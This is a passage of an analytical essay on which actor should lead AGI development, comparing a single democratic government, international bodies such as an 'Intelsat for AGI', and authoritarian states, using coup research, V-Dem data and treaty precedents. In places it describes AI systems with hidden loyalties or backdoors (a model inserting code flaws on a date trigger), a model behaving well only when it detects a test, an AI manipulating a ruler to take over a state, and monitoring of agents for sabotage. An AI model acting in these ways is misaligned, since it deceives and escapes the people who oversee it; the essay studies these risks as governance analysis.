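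This counts against the single-leader argument, although the comparison is imperfect. The war with Japan was still going on, and delay might have led to more deaths. The scientists also took at least one danger seriously despite the secrecy, since they calculated in advance whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere.

Civilians also had a formal role through the Interim Committee, which the government set up in 1945 to advise the president on the use of the bomb and the future of nuclear energy. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that four physicists advised the committee, but they were not full members and their advice was not binding. Other scientists on the project wrote the Franck Report and the Szilard Petition to oppose using the bomb on Japan, without success. Hastings-Woodhouse would therefore make technical experts full members of an AGI board and give the board binding authority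 over technical safety.

### When voters want caution and the executive wants speed

Americans are increasingly anxious about AI safety, Curi reports, while their president wants to win. Voters in a democracy can respond by electing different leaders, and their representatives can pass laws that courts enforce. But these remedies take time. The next presidential election is in November 2028, and the appeals court in Washington ruled 206 days after Hegseth's determination, more than twice the leading company's apparent lead of about three months.

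A longer lead would therefore make democratic control more useful. With three months to spare, a government would have to rely on the caution of whoever was already in charge. Two years would give Congress time to hold hearings and pass a law, and voters would get at least one national election. But voters can't demand caution in a project they know nothing about, and a government has strong reasons to keep an AGI project secret.

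Congress could avoid some of this delay if, before a national project began, it created a board with the power to stop training. A president who wanted speed could veto the law, and overriding the veto would take a two-thirds majority in each chamber. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, September 2026) described Congress as divided and inactive on AI regulation.

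## Would a government that led in AI stay democratic?

The case for a democracy leading in AI depends on whether voters, courts and legislators can still restrain their government once it has very powerful AI. They might not be able to, because AI that protects a government from foreign rivals could also help its leaders escape control at home. A country can lose most of its checks on power while it still holds elections.

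### Why rulers have needed other people

Rulers depend on soldiers, officials and workers to carry out their orders, and these people sometimes refuse. In August 1991, an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days. In December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly, but enough legislators got inside to vote down martial law within hours. The Constitutional Court later partly credited soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly.

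Officials can also bring down a leader by resigning. Sri Lanka's president left office in 2022 after mass protests and resignations across the government, as Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026) recount in the V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2026*.

AI that could do these people's jobs would make their refusal matter much less. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, said in an interview with 80,000 Hours that the Industrial Revolution helped democracy because countries gained from having an educated and free population. He thinks AI could reverse this. A government would have less to fear from a strike if its income came from automated industry, and less to fear from a mutiny if its forces were automated.

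An illegal plan is more likely to be exposed if it needs more people. Suppose it needs the help of 100 people, each with an independent 5 percent chance of exposing it. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or more than 99 percent. If AI does most of the work and the plan needs only five people, the chance falls to about 23 percent. Real conspirators choose their helpers carefully and watch one another, so both figures are probably too high, but the difference between them would remain.

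Replacing 95 people with 95 copies of one model would not restore the protection, because the copies would tend to make the same choice. They might all refuse if the developer has trained the model to refuse such plans, and that would be a stronger check than human conscience has usually been, but none will refuse if the developer has trained it to obey.

### Three ways AI could help a small group

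*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways AI could make it easier for a few people to seize power. The paper assumes that the AI does what its controllers want, so none of the three requires an alignment failure.

| Danger | What it means | Warning signs | Proposed safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loyalty to the head of an institution | AI replaces staff and openly obeys a president, general or chief executive | AI takes over sensitive jobs, and nobody has settled what it does with an unlawful order | Rules that put the law above any one person, and several people in charge of military AI |
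| Concealed loyalty | AI appears to serve everyone but secretly serves one person or group | Very few people oversee training, and outsiders cannot inspect the models | Independent audits, strong internal security and approval by several people for changes |
| Exclusive access | A few people can use AI far more capable than anyone else has | Leaders hold back their best models or hide what those models can do | Disclosure of capabilities, logs of internal use and access for other branches of government |

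There is some evidence that concealed loyalty is possible, though it sounds the most far-fetched. In an experiment by Anthropic, a model wrote secure code when told that the year was 2023 and inserted flaws when told it was 2024. Davidson said in the interview that the models of the time were too crude to sustain a sophisticated deception under thorough testing. He expected this to change, and pointed out that human spies can fool their colleagues for years.

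Davidson also argues that anyone who worries about AI systems developing hidden goals by accident should worry more about people adding them on purpose, since skilled people would be working to hide them. That seems right about technical feasibility. A conspirator would still have to hide the work from colleagues, which is why Davidson's concern grows once AI does most of the research. Models that build their successors could then pass on a hidden loyalty, and later audits might rely on AI tools with the same loyalty.

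Exclusive access to the best AI is a simpler danger. Davidson expects that a developer with superhuman AI could run hundreds of millions of copies of it. Someone who secretly diverted 1 percent of that computing power would have the equivalent of at least a million capable people working on a plan to take power. Legislators and judges with last year's models, or with better ones they didn't trust enough to use, might not recognise the plan in time to stop it.

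Sharing the best models with everyone would remove the advantage but also help criminals and foreign states. As a compromise, Davidson proposes deciding who gets access to each capability separately. A government could give the best tools for political strategy to 100 members of each party in Congress, and to people in the courts and the intelligence services, without releasing them to the public. It could withhold help with biological weapons from all of these people.

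Most of these safeguards must be in place early. While a project still employs thousands of people, a rule that nobody may use an unmonitored model looks like an ordinary precaution against spies and rogue employees, and the project's leaders have little reason to exempt themselves. Once only a handful of people remain, they could drop the rule and few others would know.

### Which leaders are exposed to which kind of takeover

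Davidson distinguishes three routes to power. In a military coup, the plotters turn the existing armed forces against the government. In a gradual takeover, which political scientists call autocratisation, an elected leader removes the checks on their own office. In the third, which he calls "self-built hard power", a group builds its own armed forces or economic strength and overwhelms the state.

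Only a democracy can be gradually taken over by its elected leader, so this risk is greatest if a democratic government leads in AI. An elected leader already has legal authority and is often popular. If the national AI project reports to the president, the president's side could also have better AI for persuasion and political strategy than the opposition has.

Any state that automates its armed forces risks a military coup. More than 200 coups succeeded worldwide in the second half of the twentieth century, mostly in countries that were not mature democracies. Davidson doubts that rich democracies can rely on this record once AI runs their weapons, because a coup would no longer need thousands of willing soldiers. Authoritarian states also face this risk, but a coup there might only replace one unelected ruler with another.

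Company executives have no army and no claim to public office, so they would have to build up power and be far ahead of their government as well as their competitors. However, they could contribute to a coup from a weaker position if the armed forces adopted models that the executives had secretly made loyal to themselves. A government that takes over a company to prevent a corporate power grab might therefore acquire models with these hidden loyalties. An international body would face some of each risk, most obviously from the government that hosts its computers.

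Davidson thinks a powerful person is more likely to keep seeking a little more power, with a respectable reason each time, than to plan a takeover from the start. A president might limit access to a model for fear of Chinese spies, then require it to follow presidential orders quickly in a crisis. Both steps could be sensible, but together they would give one person a great deal of control.

### How often democracies erode

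Elected governments are weakening democracy in many countries without advanced AI. Nord and colleagues counted 87 democracies and 92 autocracies at the end of 2025. They found 44 countries becoming more autocratic and 18 becoming more democratic. Twenty-eight of the 44 were democracies when their decline began, and 15 of those are no longer democracies.

That 54 percent failure rate leaves out nine other democracies that declined and have since begun to recover, four of which broke down along the way. If we include them, democracy broke down in 19 of 37 cases, or about half. We can learn little from this about healthy democracies, since all 37 had already begun to decline, but it suggests that a decline is a serious threat once it is under way.

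Wealth seems to help democracies survive. Przeworski and Limongi (1997), in *Modernization*, found that no democracy had ever fallen in a country with an income per person above $6,055 in 1985 prices, the level of Argentina in 1975. The United States is far above that level, but so was Hungary when Viktor Orbán returned to power in 2010, and V-Dem has classified Hungary as an autocracy since 2018. The disagreement is partly about definitions, because Przeworski and Limongi looked mainly at whether an opposition could win elections, while V-Dem also looks at how free and fair those elections are. Even so, wealth may protect a democracy better against military coups than against elected leaders who slowly weaken the courts and the press.

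A long history of democracy does not guarantee that a country will stay democratic. Venezuela had been a democracy for about 40 years when Hugo Chávez took office and began to dismantle its checks and balances. Botswana had been a democracy for more than 50 years when its democracy began to weaken, though voters then removed the ruling party in 2024 and the decline stopped.

The United States is the most important case for the single-leader argument. V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index runs from 0 to 1 and combines fair elections with civil liberties, the rule of law and checks on the executive. The American score fell 24 percent, from 0.75 in 2024 to 0.57 in 2025, and the country dropped from 20th to 51st in the world. Nord and colleagues calculate that a decline of this size took Orbán over four years and Narendra Modi in India about a decade. The score for Congress's ability to constrain the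 president fell most, from 0.86 to 0.61, while the score for the courts fell only from 0.90 to 0.84.

There are reasons to be careful with these numbers. V-Dem relies heavily on country experts' judgement. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, Little and Meng (2024) found little evidence of a global decline when they used more objective measures, such as how often incumbents lose elections. V-Dem also updates its scores for elections only in election years, so the 2025 figure still reflects the 2024 vote, which Nord and colleagues consider free and fair. It would not show any later change in how fairly the country runs its elections.

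But the speed of the decline is a problem for anyone who wants a democracy to have a long lead. If the V-Dem figures are even roughly right, the two years that would give Congress time to pass a safety law would also be long enough for a president to weaken Congress. This president would also have better AI than anyone else in the country.

### How likely is an AI-enabled takeover?

When 80,000 Hours asked Davidson for the chance that a tiny group would seize control of the United States, he declined to give a number and said that any figure would be made up, but he would not be confident that it was below 1 percent. The description of another interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, gives his estimate of the chance of an AI-enabled coup over the next 30 years as 10 percent. Most of that risk would probably fall in the few years when AI first becomes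 able to replace soldiers and researchers, rather than being spread evenly at about 0.35 percent a year.

Estimates like these rest on judgement because a takeover of this kind has never happened. Davidson is concerned because coups have been common wherever people could get away with them, and AI may let people get away with them in places where they couldn't before. His main reason for hope is that power is still widely shared. Nearly everyone who has some of it today, including most employees of the AI companies, would lose from a takeover and has a reason to support safeguards now.

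The difference between a 1 percent and a 10 percent risk of a power grab could decide whether a national project is a good idea. Suppose that merging American projects raises that risk by half. The merger would add 5 percentage points to a 10 percent risk, but only half a point to a 1 percent risk. In an earlier example, a merger cut an 8 percent risk of AI takeover by a quarter, or 2 points. If a power grab and an AI takeover are equally bad, someone who believes the 10 percent estimate should oppose that merger, and someone who believes the 1 percent estimate should support it.

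### Would the existing checks hold?

The United States has many separate centres of power, and a sceptic can reasonably doubt that one group could capture them all. The armed forces, the intelligence agencies and the FBI guard their independence from one another. The states run elections and have their own police. Courts can declare orders unlawful, several companies sell advanced AI, and developers can train their models to refuse to help with a coup. Plotters would have to overcome most of these obstacles.

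Rival agencies are a good defence against a power grab by a group inside one of them. If the army's AI began to behave strangely, another agency might notice and warn Congress. This works best when the agencies use models from different developers. In a country with one national project, every agency would depend on the same models, so a loyalty hidden in those models could be present in every agency.

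A national AI project would leave federalism legally intact. Governors would still command the state police, and local officials would still count the votes. But the states would have no American source of comparable AI outside the project, and a president can in some circumstances take control of a state's National Guard. The states' independence would then depend on whether a state with weaker AI could resist the federal government.

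Courts have held up better than Congress on V-Dem's measures. When the Supreme Court struck down some of President Trump's tariffs, he attacked the justices but then imposed a new 10 percent tariff under a different law. This showed some respect for the court's authority, but also how easily a president can work around a ruling. Judges need evidence, and officials to carry out their orders. A secret AI project would make evidence harder to get, because the government can ask a court to exclude state secrets, and fewer outside experts would be able to tell the court what the models could do.

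Davidson sees no technical reason why developers couldn't build models that refuse unlawful orders, since companies already train models to refuse many kinds of requests. It is harder to agree on what the models should do when the president and a court disagree about the law. If developers published the models' rules, as some companies do with their specifications, outsiders could at least find gaps like this one before a crisis.

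A model that obeys the law is also a weak defence against someone who can change the law. El Salvador's constitution banned immediate re-election, but President Nayib Bukele won a second term in 2024 after his party's majority in Congress had replaced the Supreme Court's judges. In 2025 Congress abolished presidential term limits. A model that followed the law as the courts interpreted it might have helped him at every step. To refuse, it would need an idea of legitimacy that goes beyond current law, and many people would object to a company or a government agency defining legitimacy for it.

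A national project could still write refusals into its models, but nobody outside it would have a model good enough to test them. Outside testing would disappear along with competition between suppliers, the one check that a single national project removes completely. Davidson thinks even one additional project would help a lot, since each could use its own AI to search the other's for hidden loyalties. He suggests that separate teams inside a single project could do something similar if they trained their systems independently. This would be weaker, because a president who controlled the project could merge the teams. A second developer outside the government would be harder to remove, but keeping one would mean accepting some of the competition that the national project was supposed to end.

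## Would an international body be a safer leader?

Governments that own an AI project together could check one another from inside it. If one member's president tried to take control, the others could use their votes, and perhaps their computers, to resist. How well this would work depends on the kind of body, and people use the term "international body" for at least four different things.

| Type | What it does | Closest precedent | AI proposal | Would it lead in AI? |
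|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectorate | Checks that national projects follow agreed rules | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | International AI Agency | No |
| Shared laboratory | Does research that its members fund, while others continue theirs | CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva | "CERN for AI" | Only if it outspent the companies |
| Treaty monopoly | Does the most dangerous work itself while members ban it elsewhere | The failed Baruch Plan of 1946 | MAGIC | Yes, by law |
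| Jointly owned company | Raises money from states, hires contractors and sells a service | Intelsat, the satellite consortium | "Intelsat for AGI" | Yes, if members stop competing with it |

An inspectorate could have a lot of power without building AI itself. Belfield proposes an agency that would certify how each country regulates advanced AI, and countries without a certificate could not import the best chips. These chip controls might be easier to enforce than nuclear controls because only one to three companies carry out many of the steps in making AI chips, while between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the goods that nuclear suppliers control. The case for chip controls is much weaker if better algorithms let developers train dangerous models with fewer chips.

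People use "CERN for AI" to describe different plans. Some want a public laboratory that can compete with the large companies, while others want one that works mainly on safety. Neither version would stop anyone else from building AGI, but the proposed Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) would. Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed it in 2023 as the only institution in the world permitted to develop advanced AI. Its members would enforce a moratorium on everyone else, though the proposal left open how governments might agree to one.

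### Intelsat for AGI

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) contains the most detailed design. Its author tentatively considers this design the best feasible option, but shared it as unfinished work and expects many of the details to be wrong.

Nine countries would found the project. The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany are essential to the chip industry. Taiwan would not be a founder, which might make it easier for China to join later. The project would hire one or more existing companies to build its models and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise be. Members would need the project's approval to train their own models with more than 10²⁷ operations.

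So the project would gain its lead partly by speeding up. Forethought would accept an earlier AGI in exchange for more control over its development, including the ability to stop and start. That is a bad trade if the members speed up development and then can't agree to stop it.

| Holder | Share of equity | Can it vote? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The other eight founders | 15% in total | Yes |
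| Later members | Up to 23%, in stages | Countries can, companies and individuals can't |
| All countries in good standing | 10% | Unclear |

The United States could settle most questions alone. Major decisions, such as what the models' constitution may contain and when to deploy a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders.

The two-thirds vote is a weaker check than it looks, because the United States could reach two-thirds by itself if companies and individuals bought the whole 23 percent. Nobody could vote those shares, so the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5 percent, unless the rules counted the unused votes. The only remaining check would be the need for six founders, which Forethought's draft treaty leaves out.

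The design also includes physical checks. Half of the data centres would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of all nine founding countries would have access to kill switches. If the technology allowed it, the project would encrypt its models and give each founder a piece of each one, so that nobody could decrypt a model without the pieces held by at least six founders.

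### If the first project became a world government

Much of this design makes more sense if the first AGI project could end up governing the world. Suppose the project solves alignment and its board keeps the final say over its AI. If AI research speeds up enough, the board soon controls superintelligence while everyone else has something far weaker. Forethought thinks the project might then automate more than 99 percent of the economy, prevent others from developing superintelligence and claim the resources of space. The project could still hand power back, for instance by giving its models to other governments, but nobody could force it to.

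Forethought claims only that this could happen, and that the possibility is serious enough to affect the design. A board that might end up ruling the world should include several governments, so that the others can resist if one becomes authoritarian. Its charter should be temporary, because people would design a better world government after more thought and with the help of advanced AI. Under the draft treaty, members would have to make permanent arrangements within five years of developing AGI, and by 2045 at the latest. But if superintelligence quickly followed AGI, the temporary charter would cover the whole period in which the project became dominant.

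Voting shares would be fixed because AI might allow very fast population growth, through digital citizens or artificial wombs and robot childcare. If every person had a vote, the country that grew fastest could take over. Votes would also be weighted, because with one vote per country, about 100 smaller countries would each have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States. Forethought admits that fixed weights could become badly disproportionate as populations changed.

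Forethought also prefers a coalition of democracies to a body open to every country on equal terms. The United States would be unlikely to give up that much power, and Forethought thinks moving from autocracy to a democratic coalition matters far more than moving from that coalition to a body that represents everyone. It cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64 percent of people approved of government by the military or a strong leader, compared with 31 percent in the countries most likely to join the project.

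This is only a weak reason to prefer the smaller group. Governments would cast the votes, not survey respondents, and a country where nearly a third of people like the idea of a strong leader could still elect one. Forethought also argues that few leaders of democracies want to be dictators, so the median leader in a coalition is much less likely to want this than a single leader picked at random. Weighted voting removes much of that advantage because the American president, with 52 percent of the votes, would be the median voter on every ordinary decision. V-Dem's figures for the United States make this problem hard to dismiss.

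### Could the other members stop a reckless decision?

The original Intelsat gave American allies limited power to block American decisions. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States began with 60.1 percent of the votes in 1964 and could never fall below 50.5 percent under the interim agreements. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed American support plus another 12.5 percent of the votes, so at least some Europeans had to agree. On budgets, contracts and launches, however, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 percent after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly that share, so with their support the United States could overrule Europe after 60 days.

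Most Intelsat decisions were in fact unanimous. Perhaps the Americans listened to their allies, or perhaps the allies saw little point in objecting.

An AGI project with the six-founder rule would give allies a firmer veto over deployment. Suppose each founder has a 30 percent chance of mistaking a dangerous model for a safe one. If the United States decides alone, the project has a 30 percent chance of deploying it. If at least five of the other eight founders must also approve, the chance falls to about 2 percent, provided they all judge independently. The real chance would probably be higher, because they would all be reading test results from the same contractor. A founder with its own testers, such as the United Kingdom with its AI Security Institute, would add more protection than one that only voted.

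The veto might also come too late, because a model that escaped during training could do damage before anyone voted on deployment. Forethought's list of major decisions does not include starting a training run, so allies would have to restrain training through the project's safety policy, which needs a two-thirds vote, or with a kill switch.

CERN shows that equal votes can work among countries of very different sizes. Germany pays roughly a fifth of the budget and has one vote on the governing council, the same as the smallest member. But a country that is outvoted at CERN helps pay for physics it didn't want. Few governments would accept equal votes if being outvoted might mean disaster or subjection.

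The Baruch Plan failed partly because of this fear. In June 1946, the American financier Bernard Baruch proposed a UN authority that would own or control all dangerous nuclear work, starting with uranium mines. No country could veto the punishment of a violator, and the United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union expected America's friends to outvote it and wanted a ban on the bombs first. On December 30, the UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

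### Could the host country seize the project?

The American report behind the Baruch Plan suggested spreading nuclear plants across several countries. A government that seized the plants on its territory would alert the others, which would still have plants of their own. Forethought applies the same logic to data centres, but the warning would give other countries less time to respond, because a government could use a working AI system the day it seized it, whereas after seizing a nuclear plant it would still have had to build bombs.

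Kill switches and encrypted models are meant to close that gap. But a model has to be decrypted somewhere while it runs, half of the computers would be on American soil, and most of the engineers would probably be American. If those engineers could train a replacement within a few months, the other founders would only delay the United States by withholding their pieces of the old model. They could also withhold chips and chipmaking machines in response, but that would hurt the United States only if it still needed new chips.

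Intelsat is a partly encouraging precedent. An American company, COMSAT, managed the system for its first 15 years, and the United States gave up its majority as promised. The permanent agreements, in force from 1973, capped the American vote at 40 percent. But all parties had expected American technological dominance to decline, and armed forces had their own satellites. Forethought concedes that the United States may be less willing to give up control in this way if its dominance is growing, as it would be in a successful AGI project.

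CERN has no comparable problem. A host country would gain little by seizing it, because its founding convention excludes military work and requires it to make its results public.

The IAEA depends on each country to let its inspectors stay. North Korea expelled them in December 2002 and tested a nuclear weapon less than four years later. Other countries had plenty of warning but did not stop the test. A working kill switch would at least not depend on the host country's permission.

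### Would it decide in time?

International projects have taken years to agree on or build, while the leading AI company seems to be about 93 days ahead at most. The United States and its allies took two years to agree on the interim Intelsat treaty, from August 1962 to August 1964, which was fast for a new international organisation. The permanent agreements came into force four years after the first conference on them in 1969. The IAEA began work more than three years after President Eisenhower proposed it. CERN's council approved the Large Hadron Collider in 1994, and the machine started in 2008. Intelsat's 60-day wait to break a deadlock would use up almost two-thirds of a 93-day lead.

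Slowness is less of a problem once the project has a monopoly. If nobody else may train advanced models, a board that argues for six months loses little, and its caution is an advantage. Whether training continues during the argument then matters more than how long the argument lasts. Pausing training until the members agree to continue is much safer than letting it run until they agree to stop.

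Kill switches that any one founder can use come close to the second rule. But if each of nine governments had a 2 percent chance per month of halting the project for a bad reason, such as a trade dispute, one of them would do so about every six months. The members might then agree to remove the switches. Requiring two governments to act together would prevent most false alarms, but it would slow a real emergency stop.

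None of this helps if AGI arrives before the treaty. For that case, Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) suggests a more modest plan in which the United States would pause frontier development for a month once AI crossed agreed capability thresholds, and invite other countries to draft treaties. A month is very short for diplomacy, but the leading company could pause that long without losing its apparent lead. Forethought is unsure whether enforcement would work.

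### Leaks, outsiders and authoritarian members

Involving more governments means more people could leak the technology. A commenter on the forum version of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* thought that preventing its spread would be hard, if not impossible, and that this alone could make the proposal unworkable. To reduce the risk, Forethought suggests keeping the founding group small, starting with countries that already share intelligence, and giving later members less access. Splitting the encrypted models would also help, since a thief would need several pieces, but it would not protect the training methods, which researchers know from memory.

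Forethought proposes rewarding excluded countries that stop training frontier models, to make them less likely to sabotage the project. These countries would get cheap access to some of the project's models, a share of the profits and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that refused to stop would lose all AI-related trade.

China would receive only a small share under this formula. The 10 percent set aside for countries in good standing is divided among them, half equally and half by population. If every country qualified, China would own about 0.9 percent of the project in exchange for giving up models that may be only a few months behind the best American ones. A small share of an enormous new economy could still be worth a great deal, but China would have to trust a promise that nobody could enforce once the project was dominant. The Soviet Union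 refused a similar bargain in 1946, which would have required it to accept controls while the United States still had its bombs.

China could instead join as a later member and buy shares. Its membership would reduce the danger of a race, though Forethought is reluctant to give authoritarian governments much formal power. Under its voting rules, those governments would have hardly any, because the nine founders would hold 67 percent of the votes, just enough to pass a major decision against everyone else.

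### Bostrom's alternative

Nick Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* proposes having one or more ordinary corporations develop AGI instead of creating a new intergovernmental organisation. People and institutions around the world could buy shares in these corporations. Governments would set the rules for responsible development, companies would strengthen their internal governance, and everyone would try to reduce the risk that a state expropriates the investors. Countries could add international agreements where desirable and feasible. Bostrom considers the model very imperfect but more practical than copies of the Manhattan Project, CERN or Intelsat, especially if AGI is close.

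Broad international ownership is more practical, since much of it exists already. Investors can buy Anthropic's shares on the stock exchange, but its founders control the shareholder vote, so foreign investors can share in the profits without being able to slow the company down. Broad ownership might make other countries less hostile to the leader, because their citizens would lose money if it failed, but it would not stop the home government from taking control. Protection against a power grab would depend on national laws and corporate boards, which might fail under a dominant company, and on any international agreements governments add.

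### What governments have been willing to sign

Governments have so far discussed rules and inspections rather than a joint project. In September 2026, twenty-two leaders endorsed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), a statement published by the office of Finland's president. They asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crossed capability thresholds.

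On November 23, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged countries to develop within a year a framework for managing AI risks, with independent and credible oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). He leaves office at the end of December (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026), so his successor will have to pursue the framework.

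The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which President Emmanuel Macron hosted on November 9, includes nine countries, among them France, the United Kingdom, Japan and Canada, and nine companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, according to Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). Developers promised to maintain ways to shut down their models, including during training, and to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The signatories did not set shared limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, although the US Treasury secretary took part in the discussions.

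The Paris text also rejects a sole leader, saying that "No actor, be it a State, a company or an international organization" can manage all the risks alone.

American opposition is the largest obstacle to any of the four designs. President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that the United States totally rejected attempts to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI (Xinhua, *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI*, 2026). *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026) reports that his officials also planned to press other G20 countries not to create new AI oversight bodies.

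Forethought replies that allies have more leverage than they use. They could withhold chipmaking machines, close their markets to American AI or forbid their citizens to work on American projects. It accepts that such threats look unlikely today, but expects governments to behave differently if they think AGI is near and fear losing all their power. Of the eight allies on its list of founders, all but New Zealand and South Korea endorsed the September statement or the Paris Call. That gives the allies some basis for negotiating as a group, as European countries did over Intelsat.

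In June, a senior US State Department official dismissed global governance but called for partnerships among free-market economies, according to Prokerala's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reports that China does not oppose international oversight within the UN. China has a veto in the UN Security Council, and the United States would dominate a club of its allies, so each country is most open to the forum where it would be hardest to overrule. A US-controlled club would be the easiest international leader to create, but it would offer the least protection if the American government became the wrong actor.

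## Would an authoritarian leader be more likely to lose control of its AI?

Most people who oppose an authoritarian lead in AI worry about what the rulers would do with systems they control. A separate objection is that such a state would be worse at controlling its systems in the first place. People often mix up the two. In an online discussion, *Why is it worse for x risk for China to win*, one participant describes hearing the same person cite a higher risk of AI takeover on one occasion and Chinese values on another. If only the first objection is sound, an authoritarian state with a long lead could still be a safe leader in the narrow sense that its AI would stay under human control.

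Authoritarian governments also differ from one another. In a personalist regime, one ruler makes the important decisions and can dismiss anyone who objects. In a party state, a large organisation governs through its own ranks and procedures. China is the only authoritarian country with AI developers close to the frontier. It is a party state, though Xi Jinping has taken much of the party's power for himself. Much of the evidence about authoritarian mistakes comes from Russia and the Soviet Union, and it may not apply to China.

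### How bad news gets lost

*Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace, 2022) treats every government as a feedback system that acts, learns how its actions turned out and adjusts. In a democracy, elections, opposition parties and journalists supply much of that information, though often badly. An authoritarian government punishes many of the people who would supply it and then depends on its own officials, who have good reasons to hide their failures.

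One example is Wuhan in late 2019. After the SARS epidemic of 2003, China had built an online system for reporting infectious diseases. Officials in Wuhan did not use it because they had more to lose from reporting than from staying silent. They punished Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned of a SARS-like illness, and until an important local political meeting was over, they kept announcing that there were no new cases.

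An AI project has similar layers. Suppose an engineer notices that a model behaves well only when it detects a test, and reports this through a chain of five people to someone who can stop the training run. The warning arrives 77 percent of the time if each of the five has a 95 percent chance of passing it on, but only 33 percent of the time if each has an 80 percent chance. Critics who can publish give the warning another route, but authoritarian states tend to silence them.

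Rulers can make this worse through the people they promote. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* (2023) presents a model in which repression and bad decisions reinforce each other. Repression reduces the immediate threat to a ruler but makes losing power later worse for the ruler, who then values loyalty more and competence less. This makes a disastrous choice more likely. It can happen even in highly institutionalised regimes, so it can happen in party states too. The model is theoretical rather than empirical. Still, an official picked for loyalty may be unable to tell whether an AI is safe or only appears safe, and may be unwilling to report that it isn't safe.

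In *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, an interview with Nathan Gardels, the historian Yuval Noah Harari discusses whether AI might help rulers get around their officials. The Soviet Union sent its information to a centre where people could not process it fast enough. AI can process far more, so it might favour centralised states. But Harari points out that AI also makes mistakes, and a dictatorship lacks the courts, free media and elections that could correct them. Farrell and colleagues add that a government that uses machine learning to find and remove complaints also removes its own evidence that a policy is failing. They think democracies are vulnerable too, because floods of machine-written comments could drown out what voters think.

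### How many people would an AI have to win over?

Harari also argues that an AI could take over a dictatorship by manipulating the dictator, since whoever controls an autocrat controls the state. Powerful subordinates killed, overthrew or manipulated dozens of Roman emperors, while no emperor fell to a democratic revolution. Autocrats tend to be paranoid, which makes them easy to manipulate, and Harari gives Vladimir Putin as an example of a paranoid leader whom an AI could manipulate very easily.

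This argument is much stronger for a personalist ruler than for a committee. Suppose an AI has a 20 percent chance of winning over any one person. That is also its chance of capturing a state that one person rules. If it must win over four members of a seven-person committee who decide independently, its chance falls to about 3 percent. China's top decision-making body, the Politburo Standing Committee, has seven members. But if the other six defer to Xi, the committee offers little more protection than a single ruler would. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the political scientist Victor Shih treats the party's priorities and Xi's as the same when discussing how China's banks decide what to fund.

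A democratic president who controls a national AI project is also one person whom an AI could win over. The AI would still have to deceive legislators, judges and reporters, or act before they noticed, though this protection is weaker if the project is secret.

A single ruler can also misjudge AI without being manipulated. *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability* argues that, with nuclear weapons, institutions and public opinion constrain personalist leaders less, so overconfidence and over-optimistic planning influence their states' actions more. A ruler who felt sure that an AI was under control might find nobody willing to disagree.

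### Errors that better AI cannot remove

Authoritarian states also make mistakes when they use AI to watch their own citizens. In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) describe a "calibration dilemma" in systems that predict who is dangerous. A low threshold for flagging people catches innocent citizens and provokes anger, while a high one lets real opponents escape notice.

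Genuine threats are much harder to identify because they are rare. In one example, a system is 99 percent accurate and one citizen in 10,000 is a genuine threat. Among a million people, it would catch 99 of the 100 real threats but also flag 9,999 innocent people, so only about one alarm in a hundred would be correct. A more accurate system would raise fewer false alarms, but citizens adapt by using coded language or leaving their phones at home. Officials also distort the data. They may suppress alerts when their superiors want calm and inflate them when their superiors want vigilance.

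During the pandemic, China's health codes gave each person a colour that determined whether they could travel. In 2022, officials in Henan reportedly turned bank depositors' codes red to stop them from protesting about their frozen savings. Anger at such abuses and at lockdowns grew into nationwide protests that November, and on December 7 the government abruptly abandoned most of its pandemic controls.

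Anastasopoulos and Lian write about repression, but the arithmetic also applies to controlling advanced AI. When a developer in any country monitors millions of AI agents for rare acts of sabotage, most alarms will be false, and someone has to decide how many to investigate. In an authoritarian state, that person is under stronger pressure to give the answer their superiors want.

### Why an authoritarian state might keep tighter control

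Harari's history of palace intrigue can also support the opposite conclusion. A dictator who fears powerful subordinates should be terrified of a machine more capable than any of them. *China won't win the AI race but would it be much worse*, a June 2026 essay, applies this argument to China's ruling party, which is preoccupied with staying in power and so has reason to see a data centre full of artificial geniuses as a kind of invasion. On this view, that preoccupation, though the party's worst trait, makes it more trustworthy about rogue AI.

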